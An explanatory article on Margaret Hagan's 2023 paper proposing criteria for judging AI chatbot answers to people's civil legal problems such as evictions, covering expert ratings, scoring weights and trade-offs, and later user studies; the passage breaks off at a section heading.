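# Margaret Hagan's "Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help": standards for judging AI answers to people's legal problems

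## What the paper asks and where it came from

*Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help* (2023), by Margaret Hagan, is a workshop paper about how to judge the answers that AI systems give to people with legal problems. Hagan directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford Law School. She studies short exchanges in which someone without legal training describes a problem in everyday words, such as an eviction notice or a lawsuit over a debt, and asks a general chatbot like ChatGPT what to do. Hagan drafted 22 criteria for judging the replies and asked 21 people who work in or around legal help how much each one matters.

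In her title, Hagan calls the person's account a "legal problem story". It may be several paragraphs on a forum like Reddit's r/legaladvice or a few words in a search box, such as "behind on rent, can my landlord evict me?", one of her examples. People also tell these stories by phone and in person to hotlines, court help desks and legal aid offices. Hagan covers only civil justice problems, meaning non-criminal problems with housing, family, debt or work, and only the first answer a person gets after describing one.

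In 2023, public discussion of AI and law was mostly about exams. That March, researchers showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could outscore most human candidates on the Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing test that many US states share. Vince Beiser describes this in an article for Georgetown Law's magazine. The New York courts later reprinted his article and Hagan's full paper in *AI and the Legal Profession* (2024), a packet of readings for lawyers. Hagan thought the exam results mattered less for public policy than what happens when people ask chatbots for legal help. Millions of people need help with evictions, custody, debts and domestic violence, and a government needs that information to decide whether to encourage or restrain public use of chatbots.

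A bar exam is weak evidence on that point because the examiners supply the facts a candidate needs, while a tenant writing to a chatbot may leave out the state she lives in or the date of her hearing. She also needs to know what to do next more than she needs the name of a doctrine. Hagan made a related point in an interview with Marco Poggio of the legal news service Law360, *Stanford Prof On Using Legal AI To Help Real People* (2024). She said that headlines about AI in law dwell on invented court cases, a hazard of legal research, while most ordinary users ask about rules, deadlines and their rights. A model that gets the law wrong will fail both the exam and the tenant, but a model could pass the exam and still give her a poor answer. That worry is still current three years later. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), expert reviewers found that,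 across every category they examined, chatbots failed to ask for facts that a sound legal analysis required.

Hagan describes two camps. Optimists hope that AI will help people understand their rights and follow court procedure on a scale that lawyers cannot match. Skeptics fear second-class justice for people who can't afford anything better, with missed deadlines and wrong filings. Hagan does not pick a side in advance, because the choice depends on how well the systems perform, and there was no agreed way to measure that.

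### Unmet legal need, and who answers for free

Both camps start from a shortage of legal help. Americans who cannot afford a lawyer have a right to one if they are accused of a crime, but generally not if they face eviction or the loss of custody. The effort to close that gap, called "access to justice," aims to let people understand the justice system, use it and get fair treatment from it whether or not they can pay a lawyer.

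The most quoted measure of the shortage comes from *The Justice Gap* (2022), which reports that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. It was published by the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit created by Congress and the largest US funder of civil legal aid, meaning free legal services for people on low incomes. Hagan writes only of "millions" in need in her 2023 paper, but she has used the 92% figure since.

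The 92% is a share of problems, not people. In late 2021, NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,003 adults whose household income was at or below 125% of the federal poverty level. Respondents listed the civil legal problems they had personally had in the past year. Problems counted as "substantial" if respondents said they had affected them "very much" or "severely". The 92% covers substantial problems for which the person either sought no legal help or sought it and got less than they felt they needed.

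In the Legal Services Corporation's *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, the survey's detailed results, people had sought legal help for only 25% of their substantial problems, and for 66% of those they did not get all they needed. The 92% figure therefore combines the 75% of problems for which people sought no legal help with the roughly 17% for which they sought it but did not get enough. Some of the people who sought no help may have managed well enough alone, but many did not see that they had a legal problem. For 74% of the problems in the survey, respondents either thought a lawyer could not help or were unsure. Among people who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason.

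That breakdown matters more to Hagan's question than the headline number does. People who do not know that their problem is legal have little reason to call a legal aid office, but they may well describe it to a chatbot. The first reply then has to identify the legal problem as well as answer the question.

Hagan and Groff (2024), in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*, wrote that the figure had grown from 86% five years earlier. The rise may be real, but the two surveys behind these numbers do not establish it. The Legal Services Corporation warns against precise comparisons between them, partly because much of the 2022 analysis covers only substantial problems, while the 2017 study counted problems with any degree of impact. The Corporation was still quoting the figure from its latest survey in *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026), but NORC finished the interviews for that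 survey in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. The figure therefore can't show how much help, good or bad, people now get from AI.

Free legal help comes from several sources, all of them limited. Legal aid programs have income ceilings; in 2026 the ceiling for federally funded help is $41,250 for a family of four. The Legal Services Corporation reports that these programs still turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. Many courts run self-help centers for people without a lawyer, where staff explain procedures and make referrals. Nearly all the centers report more demand than they can meet, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Court-based self-help centers*. Volunteer lawyers also answer written questions on an American Bar Association website. They have answered 500,000 in ten years, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA Free Legal Answers marks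 major milestone, responding to 500K questions*, which is still a small number compared with the need.

US state laws also restrict court staff by prohibiting the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or services without a license. For more than 25 years, courts have handled this by letting staff give legal information but not legal advice. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* traces the history of that distinction. A clerk may explain to a tenant how to file a response to an eviction case, but telling her whether to file one or what to argue would be advice. Chatbots will often answer both kinds of question, and people disagree about how the prohibition applies to the companies that run them. When Poggio asked Hagan about this, she said the most productive conversations were about regulatory strategy and improving the answers, since people would keep using the tools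 anyway.

### The missing standard

Hagan looked for an existing rubric, a set of criteria with instructions for scoring an answer against them, among people who already give legal help. She wrote to the working groups of the Self-Represented Litigation Network, whose mailing list reaches justice professionals in the United States, Canada, the UK, Australia and elsewhere, and asked whether anyone who ran a hotline, chat service or advice clinic had one. She said an informal one would do, even a list of bullet points.

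Several people who replied on the mailing list said they had no rubric and would be eager to use one. A handful relied on follow-up surveys, in which clients said whether the answer had helped them understand their options and know what to do next. Others had lawyers review old chat transcripts and client feedback for anything that looked wrong. Hagan describes the profession's usual approach as "we know it when we see it". The replies are not a systematic survey, and organizations with good rubrics may not have answered. But her conclusion fits an older literature. She cites a 1976 article by R. J. Carlson on measuring the quality of legal services, whose subtitle describes this as an idea whose time has not come.

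An experienced supervisor can rely on judgment, but an engineer comparing two versions of a chatbot over thousands of questions needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. Legal benchmarks existed in 2023, and Hagan names one, LegalBench, a collaborative project to test AI models on legal tasks. But she found that such projects had barely covered the task of replying to laypeople's requests for help, although people make these requests every day.

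Hagan had two earlier attempts to build on. In one, Sam Harden, a legal technologist, asked colleagues to rate five public AI models' answers to legal questions on six points, including whether the answer was helpful, whether it gave actionable next steps and whether it contained something untrue. Hagan objected that only an expert could apply such points, because a layperson can't be sure whether an answer is helpful or where information ends and advice begins.

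The other forerunner was Hagan's own work with Al Haider. *Does Googling Justice Work?* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2023) examined whether Google's results for common legal help searches fitted the searcher's problem and jurisdiction (the state, county or city whose law governs it). They drew three broad tests from that research. The information should be local, correct for the jurisdiction and something a person can act on; it should be specific about rights, processes and services; and reaching it should require little money or effort. They also proposed two rough proxies for quality, whether the source was a public interest organization and whether it was a legal one. For chatbots, Hagan wanted a longer list of narrower items that non-experts, and perhaps eventually machines, could apply. She deliberately made the list long because she expected reviewers to strike out some items.

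Hagan claims in her abstract that the quality of an answer can be broken down into specific criteria, that people on the front line of legal help, such as legal aid lawyers, court self-help staff and administrators of legal help websites, can review those criteria, and that technologists and policymakers can build benchmarks from the results. She supports the first two claims by writing a list of criteria and having experts rate and challenge it. The third is a proposal for other people's work. The 2023 paper offers 22 draft criteria but doesn't score any chatbot answers against them, so it doesn't answer the abstract's question about the quality of a general AI platform's response.

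### The Lab, the workshop and the two versions

Hagan, who has a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in international politics from Queen's University Belfast, founded the Legal Design Lab in 2013. According to Stanford Law School's *Legal Design Lab*, the group builds and studies tools, services and policies that help people resolve legal problems, usually with courts and legal aid organizations. Much of this work is modest, such as visual guides for people with traffic tickets in Alameda County, California, and materials that prepare tenants in Lansing, Michigan, for an eviction hearing.

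The AI research grew out of that practice. From June 2023 the Lab interviewed members of the public about whether they would use a chatbot for a legal problem, and watched them try one on made-up scenarios such as an eviction notice. Hagan told Poggio that many were interested, and she wanted "engineer-friendly benchmarks" in place before such use spread further. The Lab is also trying to define good and bad output for tasks besides answering questions. Its *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* lists filling in forms, drafting demand letters to landlords and sorting cases to the right service.

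The paper has two entries on SSRN, an online repository where legal scholars post work before formal publication. The earlier is dated November 21, 2023 (abstract 4640596) and the later December 18, 2023 (abstract 4696936). Their abstracts match almost word for word, and the New York courts reprinted the later version. The dates closely match the schedule of a workshop on AI and access to justice, which took submissions until November 20 and met on December 18 in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. The workshop was part of the annual conference of JURIX, a foundation of Dutch and Flemish researchers in law and computer science.

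Hagan was one of the workshop's five organizers. JURIX (2023) called for papers of 4 to 12 pages and promised "workshop-level reviewing" for quality, relevance and diversity. The organizing committee accepted half of the submissions and extended the workshop from a planned half-day to a full day to fit the papers in, according to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Schedule for AI & A2J Jurix workshop* (2023). Another organizer, Quinten Steenhuis, also presented work there. This is a normal way to run a workshop, but acceptance is weak evidence of independent scrutiny, and the paper should be given less weight than a journal article.

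Hagan had a fifteen-minute slot directly after Harden's talk on his own ratings. She had begun emailing experts only that November, and she labeled her results a "preliminary first draft", with more interviews planned for the following weeks. A year later, at the second of these workshops, in Brno, she presented a separate follow-up paper, *Measuring What Matters*, which is listed in the program in the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Jurix 2025 AIDA2J Workshop* (2025).

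## The proposed criteria for a good legal answer

Hagan says in the abstract of her 2023 paper that there are 22 criteria. On one web page, the Stanford Legal Design Lab also says its initial list has 22, but it defines 24 there, in six groups, and does not explain the difference. The table paraphrases those 24 definitions.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Plain language | Clear, concise wording that most people understand |
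| | Visual design | An uncluttered, appealing layout |
| | Empathy | Emotional understanding and support |
| | Toxicity | Nothing offensive or hateful |
| | Empowerment | Encouragement to deal with the problem instead of avoiding it |
| Content coverage | Jurisdiction-specific | Content for the person's own state, county, city or country |
| | Actionable steps | Clear tasks, as a menu or a sequence |
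| | Legal explanation | The laws, rights and obligations related to the problem |
| | Service handoffs | Phone numbers, intake websites or sign-up forms for organizations that can help |
| | Paper and tool handoffs | Directions to official forms, paperwork and interactive tools |
| | Citations to law sources | References to statutes, cases or other primary law |
| | Elicitation | Requests for key missing facts, such as location |
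| Content quality | Robustness | Details and exceptions, for both the problem and the ways to resolve it |
| | Understanding | A full grasp of the person's problem, without oversimplifying |
| | Not generic | More than vague, high-level information |
| | No misrepresentation of procedure | No errors about deadlines, order of events, eligibility, court rules or contact details |
| | No misrepresentation of law | No errors about statutes, court judgments or other authorities |
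| | No misrepresentation of paper or tools | No errors about forms, notices, letters or legal technology |
| Content source | Legal expert source | Material from a group that legal experts run |
| | Public interest source | Material from a nonprofit or government agency |
| | Local source | Material from a group based in the person's jurisdiction |
| Informed use | Advice to see a lawyer | A suggestion to consult a local expert lawyer before acting |
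| | Warning of mistakes | A statement that the information may contain errors |
| Equity | Lack of demographic bias | No assumptions about identity, and equal detail for everyone |

The presentation group concerns how an answer reads and looks. Most of its criteria would suit a chatbot in any field, but empowerment is particularly important in law, where doing nothing can be the most harmful choice. A tenant who ignores court papers may lose her case without a hearing. The Lab's definition of empowerment refers to "strategic action", so an answer that leads her to argue with her landlord while the court deadline passes should not count as empowering.

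### What an answer contains and whether it is right

Coverage criteria are used to check what an answer contains, and quality criteria to check whether that content is accurate and thorough. For example, an answer that gives a legal aid office's phone number has a service handoff even if the number no longer works. The bad number still counts against the answer as a misrepresentation of procedure, because the Lab puts contact details under that heading.

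Separating coverage from accuracy is practical because different people can check each. The Lab suggests that a person or machine trained to spot types of content could mark coverage without judging accuracy. A volunteer with no legal training could check hundreds of answers for coverage, but checking accuracy requires someone who knows the relevant law, such as eviction procedure in the tenant's county. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for false content produced by AI legal agents, makes a similar division. One set of its grading instructions forbids the grader to judge whether cited law or legal conclusions are correct. For completeness, a case question earns 5 points if it contains the parties, the legal claim and the disputed facts, 3 if one of these is missing and 1 if more are. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* reports that the Lab has also been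 exploring which of its own criteria it could safely automate.

The division between the coverage and quality criteria is not sharp. Elicitation counts as coverage, and anyone can see whether an answer asks a question, but judging whether it asks for the fact that matters takes legal knowledge. For example, the deadline in an eviction case may depend on how the papers reached the tenant, and a grader who doesn't know this won't notice that the chatbot never asked. "Not generic" is a quality criterion, but a careful lay reader can usually spot a vague answer.

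Understanding is probably the hardest criterion to mark, because the person may have asked the wrong question. For example, one expert in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* argued that the most critical task with homeowners facing a foreclosure sale is to understand their finances, whether they qualify for an alternative, and whether a delay would help, such as by giving them time to sell the house for more. Chatbots that accepted the homeowner's framing answered the question without finding out what the homeowner needed.

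The Lab separates errors about procedure, law and paperwork, since an answer can state a statute correctly and still send the tenant to the wrong court. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written rubrics for finance and legal questions, also separates legal accuracy from procedural correctness. But it has stricter rules than the Lab for each criterion, which must test exactly one thing and be true or false in terms most readers would agree on. The Lab's procedure criterion covers both deadlines and phone numbers, so an answer with one disconnected phone number fails it just as an answer with five wrong deadlines does. The Lab also uses terms that readers could interpret differently, such as "visually appealing" and "fully understands". This vagueness is forgivable in a draft that Hagan wrote for experts to critique, but anyone scoring answers with the list would first have to decide,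 for example, how plain the language must be.

### Sources, warnings and equal treatment

The Lab calls an answer's source a "proxy" for its quality, on the assumption that groups with legal training, local knowledge and no primarily commercial motive will tend to answer better than other groups. The legal and public interest tests match the two proxies that Hagan and Al Haider had proposed for Google results.

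A tenant with a legal problem usually cannot check the answer herself, so a proxy is useful to her. But it can also lead her to trust a wrong answer or doubt a correct one. A legal aid office may leave an old page online after the legislature has changed a deadline, while a law firm that represents landlords may state the new deadline correctly. A chatbot can also misstate a good source, because it usually writes new sentences instead of copying the page.

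For informed use, an answer must advise the person to consult a local lawyer before acting, to check that the law is right and that they have applied it correctly to their situation. It must also warn that it may contain mistakes. According to the Lab, lawyers and regulators routinely call these statements essential. They are also the easiest criteria on the list to meet, because a company can attach the same two sentences to every answer, good or bad. Once all companies do so, these criteria no longer help anyone choose between chatbots. Neither statement covers privacy, although *Auditing Chatbots* points out that people who seek legal advice from a chatbot can place sensitive information outside legal protection.

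The equity group has only one criterion, and a grader cannot fully mark it from a single answer. The grader may be able to see an unfounded assumption about the tenant in that answer. But to find out whether she got as much detail as someone else would have, the grader has to send the same question several times, changing only her name or nationality, and compare the replies.

### Two answers to one tenant

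A tenant in the fictional Alder County finds eviction papers from the county court taped to her door. She tells an AI that she is behind on rent and asks what to do. Tenants there have five days from receiving the papers to file a written answer with the court.

A warm answer reads: "I'm so sorry. This must be frightening. In Alder County you have 20 days to reply. Fill in Form EV-2, take it to the court clerk and keep a copy. Alder Legal Aid can help you for free on 555-0142."

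A curt answer reads: "In Alder County you must file a written answer with the court clerk within five days of getting the papers. If you miss that, the judge can order you out without hearing from you. What day did you get them?"

Apart from the 20 days, everything in both answers is correct.

| Criterion | Warm answer | Curt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Yes | Yes |
| Empathy | Yes | No |
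| Jurisdiction-specific | Yes | Yes |
| Actionable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Service handoffs | Yes | No |
| Paper and tool handoffs | Yes | No |
| Elicitation | No | Yes |
| No misrepresentation of procedure | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **6 of 8** | **5 of 8** |

The warm answer scores higher, even though a tenant who follows it and files on the twelfth day will be a week late. A volunteer could mark the first seven rows from the text alone, and the warm answer leads 6 to 4 on those rows. Only someone who knows the five-day rule can mark the last row, and that row changes the score by just one point, the same as a missing expression of sympathy.

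### Why a plain count misleads

The problem gets worse on a longer list. Suppose a polished answer meets 20 of 22 criteria and misses two, one of them because it gives the wrong filing deadline. A plain answer contains no errors but meets only 15 criteria, because it lacks citations, forms and kind words, among other things. Counting the criteria met gives the polished answer 91% and the plain answer 68%. The Stanford Legal Design Lab has noted that not every wrong deadline ends in harm, but few people would choose the polished answer for a friend facing eviction.

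One remedy is to give some criteria more weight. If the procedure criterion counts for *w* points and each of the other 21 counts for one, the polished answer still scores 20, because it fails the procedure criterion, and the plain answer scores 14 + *w*. The plain answer scores higher only if *w* is more than 6. With a weight of 7, the plain answer scores 21 out of 28 and the polished answer scores 20.

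That is a heavier weight than many people would pick by instinct. With a weight of 3, the polished answer still wins by 20 to 17. Three is the top weight in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long legal research tasks, where every question has at least one three-point criterion for the central legal conclusion. Its main score, however, does not use the weights. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and every web address in its citations is valid. The weighted score is a secondary measure of partial credit.

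Penalties work much like weights. *PRBench* includes criteria that subtract points for things a good response should not contain. If an answer lost points for a wrong deadline instead of earning none, the polished answer would score lower than the plain one once the penalty exceeded five points.

A pass/fail condition removes the need to choose a number. A grader could reject any answer that misrepresents procedure, law or paperwork and rank the rest by how many other criteria they meet. This would reject the polished answer. Extending the condition to all 22 criteria, as *Legal Research Bench* does with its own, would reject the plain answer too. That makes sense for *Legal Research Bench* because the attorneys who wrote its criteria judged them "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for a correct answer. Hagan's criteria are not all necessary for correctness, since an answer can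 be correct without being empathetic.

Deductions and pass/fail conditions can also work together. In *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, part of the rubric covers the questions a model asks a client. The model loses one or two points for a harmless typo, and three points each time it expresses vague suspicion instead of asking a specific question, up to a maximum of six. A model that encourages someone to forge evidence, or that treats speculation as fact, loses all its points.

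Someone still has to decide which errors should disqualify an answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends testing whether tools that the public uses without a lawyer prevent mistakes that users can be expected to make, which is a reasonable starting point. Its examples are filing in the wrong forum, missing a deadline, misdescribing a remedy, taking general information for personal advice and relying on another jurisdiction's law. Most of these fit under the Lab's criteria on procedure and law. A dead phone number also falls under procedure but is not among the examples, and a grader might reasonably treat it more leniently.

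A strict condition can also favor answers that say almost nothing, because they can't get much wrong. Suppose a chatbot replies to every legal question with, "I'm sorry you're going through this. Please talk to a local lawyer before you act, as I can make mistakes." By a generous count, that reply meets 10 of the Lab's 24 criteria. It is plain, tidy, kind and inoffensive, includes both warnings, shows no bias, and misrepresents nothing. When Poggio asked Hagan about metrics in 2024, she separated "good things" that an answer should contain, such as deadlines and a plan of action, from "bad things" that it should avoid, such as imaginary laws and hateful language. A simple count gives equal credit for both, although a chatbot can avoid most of the bad things without giving any useful help. A workable pass/fail rule therefore also has to require some of the good things, perhaps at least one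 correct step that the person can take.

Approximate answers are also hard to grade under a strict rule. In *Measuring What Matters*, a post about her 2024 follow-up, Hagan gives an example of a useful answer. It tells a tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days", and adds that the period may differ in the tenant's situation. She prefers such an answer to an accurate but vague one. In a county with a five-day limit, a grader would have to decide whether to accept the answer because of the caveat or fail it because of the number.

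### Criteria that pull against each other

Weighting the criteria can't settle every difficulty, because meeting one criterion sometimes makes another harder to meet. The Lab's definition of plain language includes being concise, while robustness calls for details and exceptions. Suppose that Alder County doesn't count weekends toward its five-day deadline and allows ten days if the papers came by mail. The answer "five days" is plain but omits both rules, whereas a frightened tenant may stop reading a robust answer before she reaches the exception that applies to her.

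Leaving out an exception can also change what the answer says about the law. The rating instructions in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether one sentence preserves the legal meaning of another, include "the legal details and exceptions" in legal meaning. The Lab's call for examples of bad AI legal help lists oversimplified information that loses important nuance, but Hagan accepts in her later post that a good answer may simplify some details to keep people engaged.

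*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended legal questions, handles the conflict by grading whether a response's depth fits the issue's complexity, so a short answer to a simple question loses no points. Asking for missing facts also helps. Once the tenant says that her papers came by mail, the chatbot can give her only the ten-day rule. But this takes a second message, and Hagan's criteria apply to the first answer.

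That first answer also has to balance questions with steps the tenant can take. If she has not named her county, a confident list of steps may be wrong for her, but a reply with only questions gives her nothing to do. The AI might sensibly ask for her county and meanwhile tell her to find the date and the court's name on the papers, which is safe advice anywhere.

Warnings can work against encouragement to act. Hagan's follow-up found that excessive warnings can discourage people from doing anything, and advice to consult a lawyer "before acting" may stop a tenant who has five days to act and no money for a lawyer. Better wording removes much of the conflict. For example, "File your answer by Friday, and call legal aid today to check it" both cautions the tenant and encourages action. A grader who checks only whether an answer contains a warning would give that sentence the same credit as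 one that frightens the tenant into waiting.

An accurate answer can also be risky to follow. Many states let tenants withhold rent if the landlord fails to make necessary repairs, but Hagan points out that landlords often retaliate by starting an eviction case, and that tenants often lose if they don't follow strict procedural steps. The answer "You have the right to withhold rent" may be accurate, and it encourages action. Under the Lab's criteria, it would lose credit for the missing warning only if robustness or understanding were read broadly. Hagan later proposes a specific warning about eviction and a referral to a tenants' organization, which would help the tenant more than a general statement that chatbots make mistakes.

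Fitting the answer to the person can conflict with treating people equally. Under the elicitation criterion, the chatbot may ask about the user's "sophistication", presumably to adjust its reply. Under the equity criterion, it should give everyone the same level of detail and the same explanation of their options. If it gives a tenant with little schooling a simpler answer that leaves out one of her defenses, it tells her less than it would tell someone else. The chatbot can meet both criteria by changing only the wording and keeping all the options, but the grader's instructions would have to make that explicit.

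## How experts and users were consulted, and what they said

Hagan drafted her criteria using the earlier work on chatbots and Google results, quality rubrics from the Alberta Law Foundation, and standards that researchers were proposing for AI models in general. In November 2023 she emailed people who provide legal help to the public, build legal websites, review legal services or study how to deliver them. She interviewed 21 who volunteered.

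### The 2023 expert review

Hagan's paper lists the 21 reviewers by the roles they gave themselves. Four were legal aid lawyers and three were technologists. The others included a law librarian, a law professor, the head of an access to justice commission and several policy advocates and consultants. They knew the field well, but many probably spend more time working on systems that answer tenants' questions than answering the questions themselves. The abstract mentions court self-help staff, but the list describes nobody that way. The closest are the supervisor of a legal resource center and a worker at a court nonprofit. The paper does not give the reviewers' states or the number of people Hagan invited.

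Each interview lasted 30 minutes. Hagan shared her screen over Zoom and went through the criteria one at a time. She asked the experts to imagine they were talking to technologists at a search engine or chatbot company, who had worked with an independent company to draft the list. This may have made criticism easier, since in that scenario the list was not Hagan's own work.

The experts scored each criterion from 0 to 6 for importance, which Hagan defined as how likely it was to benefit users or protect them from harm. She told them to ignore how hard the criterion would be to measure. They could also comment, suggest new wording and propose up to three more criteria. They had half an hour to cover 22 criteria, which left less than a minute and a half for each.

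| Average score, rounded | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 6 | Plain language; toxicity; no misrepresentation of law; no misrepresentation of paper or tools |
| 5 | No misrepresentation of procedure; jurisdiction-specific; actionable steps; paper and tool handoffs; visual design; lack of demographic bias; legal expert source; not generic |
| 4 | Service handoffs; legal explanation; empathy; warning of mistakes; public interest source; local source |
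| 3 | Citations to law sources; robustness; advice to see a lawyer |

The table has only 21 criteria because the paper's ranked lists leave out "understanding", and Hagan doesn't explain why. Because the averages are rounded, 5.4 would appear one row below 5.6, so the table is poor evidence that the experts cared less about procedure than about the law itself. Hagan shows the spread of individual scores for only two criteria. The experts largely agreed that one, clear steps, was important, but disagreed about the other, empathy.

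The low scores are more surprising than the high ones, because lawyers often treat thoroughness, citations and a warning to consult a lawyer as marks of careful work. The head of the access to justice commission thought an overly comprehensive answer could do harm. A legal aid technologist said citations sometimes help but often confuse people. A court policy expert objected that disclaimers leave people "paralyzed by fear", while others thought users would ignore them.

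Many of the experts wanted AI answers to give people practical help. One legal aid attorney said an answer should help someone file for divorce, not just identify the legal issue. A consultant complained that self-help materials dwell on trials and evidence, which most people in eviction cases never reach, when people need help finding their way around the courthouse.

Most of the experts also considered accuracy essential. The law librarian pointed out that wrong information could get a person's case dismissed. But Hagan reports several dissenters. One of them, a civil justice reform advocate, thought that people "overthink this one". Rules change often, individual courtrooms have unwritten rules of their own, and even court and legal aid websites contain mistakes. On this view, demanding perfect accuracy from AI would hold it to a standard that lawyers cannot meet. The advocate still wanted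 to avoid gross errors and suggested telling people to check the procedure with their local court.

Five experts independently proposed a criterion that the tool should also ask for key facts, such as the person's location and any upcoming court date. They compared this to the intake interviews that court and legal aid staff conduct. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's web list now includes this criterion as "elicitation". It also includes "empowerment", bringing the total to 24, up from 22 in the 2023 paper. Three experts asked for a criterion on access for people with disabilities or limited English, but the web list still has none.

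### What a choice between two answers adds

Twelve of the 21 criteria in the table averaged 5 or 6. The experts could rate nearly all the criteria as important, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would give up to meet any one of them.

The two answers to the tenant in Alder County show why that matters. If the experts' averages were used as weights, the warm answer would gain 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 points for its advantages in empathy, service handoffs and paper handoffs. The curt answer would gain 5 for procedure and at most 6 for elicitation, for a total of no more than 11. The warm answer would win even though it makes the tenant miss her deadline. Hagan did not propose using the averages this way, but a developer looking for weights might well do so.

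In 2024 the Lab began asking experts to choose between whole answers. It adapted Learned Hands, an online game it had built with Suffolk University's Legal Innovation and Technology Lab. In the original game, players label people's legal problem stories by topic, and the labels help train software to recognize legal issues. In the new version, "Battle Mode", an expert sees two AI answers to the same question and picks the better one. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Interviewing Legal Experts on the Quality of AI Answers*, the players were court help staff, legal aid attorneys and hotline operators who specialize in landlord and tenant problems. This made them closer to daily legal help than many of the 2023 reviewers.

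In a pairwise comparison, the expert has to decide whether a correct deadline matters more than a kind tone and a phone number. The expert also explains the choice aloud, which helps because answers usually differ in several ways at once and the choice alone would not show which difference mattered. An expert who picked a curt answer over a warm one may have done so because the warm one gave the wrong deadline or because the curt one included a useful question. Talking through an answer can also bring up problems that nobody put on the list, such as a step that is legally correct but that tenants rarely manage to complete.

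In a related description, the Stanford Legal Design Lab says that it took questions from its earlier interviews with the public, paired them with different models' answers and built the expert-approved criteria into the game. Experts could then judge an answer on specific criteria as well as overall. That combination is better than either method alone, because the better of two answers may still be bad. For example, both might give the wrong deadline, and an expert from another county might not notice.

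The Lab's post omits the number of experts and the names of the models they compared, and it reports no results. The Lab promised a report on how well AI models answer everyday landlord-tenant questions, and Hagan told Poggio that she hoped ranking popular chatbots would help limit problems such as hallucinations. No title in the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Scholarly Publications* clearly matches that report. Evidence from other fields of law may not make up for the missing results. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubrics with preferences between answers, but it focuses on commercially valuable work and calls for similar rigor in legal aid.

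### What users did with the answers

Several of the 2023 experts based their scores on what they thought ordinary people wanted. One said the average person cares about the answer, not its source. Another said people who were going to see a lawyer would do so even without a warning. These are informed guesses, and researchers can also ask people directly what they want.

*Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI* (Hagan, 2024), published in a Royal Society journal, describes structured interviews and design sessions with members of the public. Hagan asked participants whether, how and why they would use an AI tool for a problem such as an eviction notice. They also looked at simple and complex interfaces and said how they would want to work with such a tool. Hagan wanted their views to counterbalance those of attorneys, court officials, advocates and regulators, who often speak for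 the public on what it needs from legal AI.

The Lab's students did similar research in a class in autumn 2023. The Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024) describes their 43 interviews, about half over Zoom and half at a family courthouse in Santa Clara County, California. The Zoom participants had some experience as landlords or tenants. The students approached the others in the courthouse lobby, where they found more people who had rarely or never used AI.

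Each participant imagined coming home to an eviction notice and then asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing for help. They sent an average of 1.6 messages, which supports Hagan's decision to focus on the first answer, though people facing a real eviction might send more. Such short exchanges also show why it matters that a chatbot asks for missing facts. One beginner typed just "renters rights", without mentioning the state or that an eviction had begun.

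Participants' average trust in the tool, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 2.3 before they used it to 3.4 afterwards. This increase is not necessarily good, because the students also saw the chatbots invent legal organizations and cases. Some participants praised an answer because it "sounded legit". A handful said they did not trust the tool but seemed to accept specific facts from it, such as the number of days in an ordinance, which survey questions about trust alone would not have shown.

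### The follow-up study

Hagan's JURIX 2024 paper, *Measuring What Matters*, combined the views of users and experts. According to her summary, the study had three parts: 46 community members tested AI legal help tools and gave feedback, 21 legal professionals ranked the importance of quality criteria, and legal experts rated real AI answers.

The 21 professionals are probably the 2023 reviewers, since the number and task are the same, but Hagan doesn't specify this in her summary. They could be a new group, because the 2023 paper mentioned plans for more interviews within weeks, which should have raised the total. Without confirmation that the groups are different, it would be wrong to count 42 experts or to treat the second paper's low ranking for citations as independent support for the first paper's. The 46 community members may also include some of the students' 43 participants.

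Users and experts both gave citations low priority. Hagan says most users do not read them, but some can use them to check an answer or to show a landlord that they know their rights. She therefore recommends including a few citations and explaining why they matter. She also found that heavy warnings can discourage people from acting, as the court policy expert had predicted in 2023.

Procedural errors, including wrong deadlines, court names and filing steps, emerged as the most harmful kind. In the 2023 ratings, procedure had scored slightly below substantive law. Either the rounding or the method may explain the change. An expert can work out the consequences more easily after seeing a tenant sent to the wrong court than after reading "does not misrepresent any procedural steps" on a list and having to imagine the mistake.

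Besides withholding rent, Hagan considers it risky to use the rights to record the police, file a complaint against an employer or dispute a debt, because a person can follow the law and still suffer retaliation.

Hagan derives four dimensions of quality from these findings. Accuracy means that the legal information is correct and that the answer gives enough context where using a right is risky. Actionability means that the answer gives concrete steps to take. Empowerment means that it helps people feel able to handle the problem. Strategic caution means that it avoids causing unnecessary fear or discouraging action.

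The name "strategic caution" is a little misleading. An answer does well on it by not frightening people needlessly, and the warning about withholding rent belongs under accuracy. A developer who took "caution" to mean more disclaimers would make the answers worse by Hagan's standard.

The paper also proposes a scoring rubric, which the Lab's website describes as a set of positive and negative criteria. Hagan suggests that organizations use it to audit chatbots regularly and to train human or AI graders. Her summary does not report how many answers the experts rated, which models wrote them or how often each type of error occurred. It is therefore better evidence for her view of which problems matter than for how common they are.

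### When an imprecise answer is worth more

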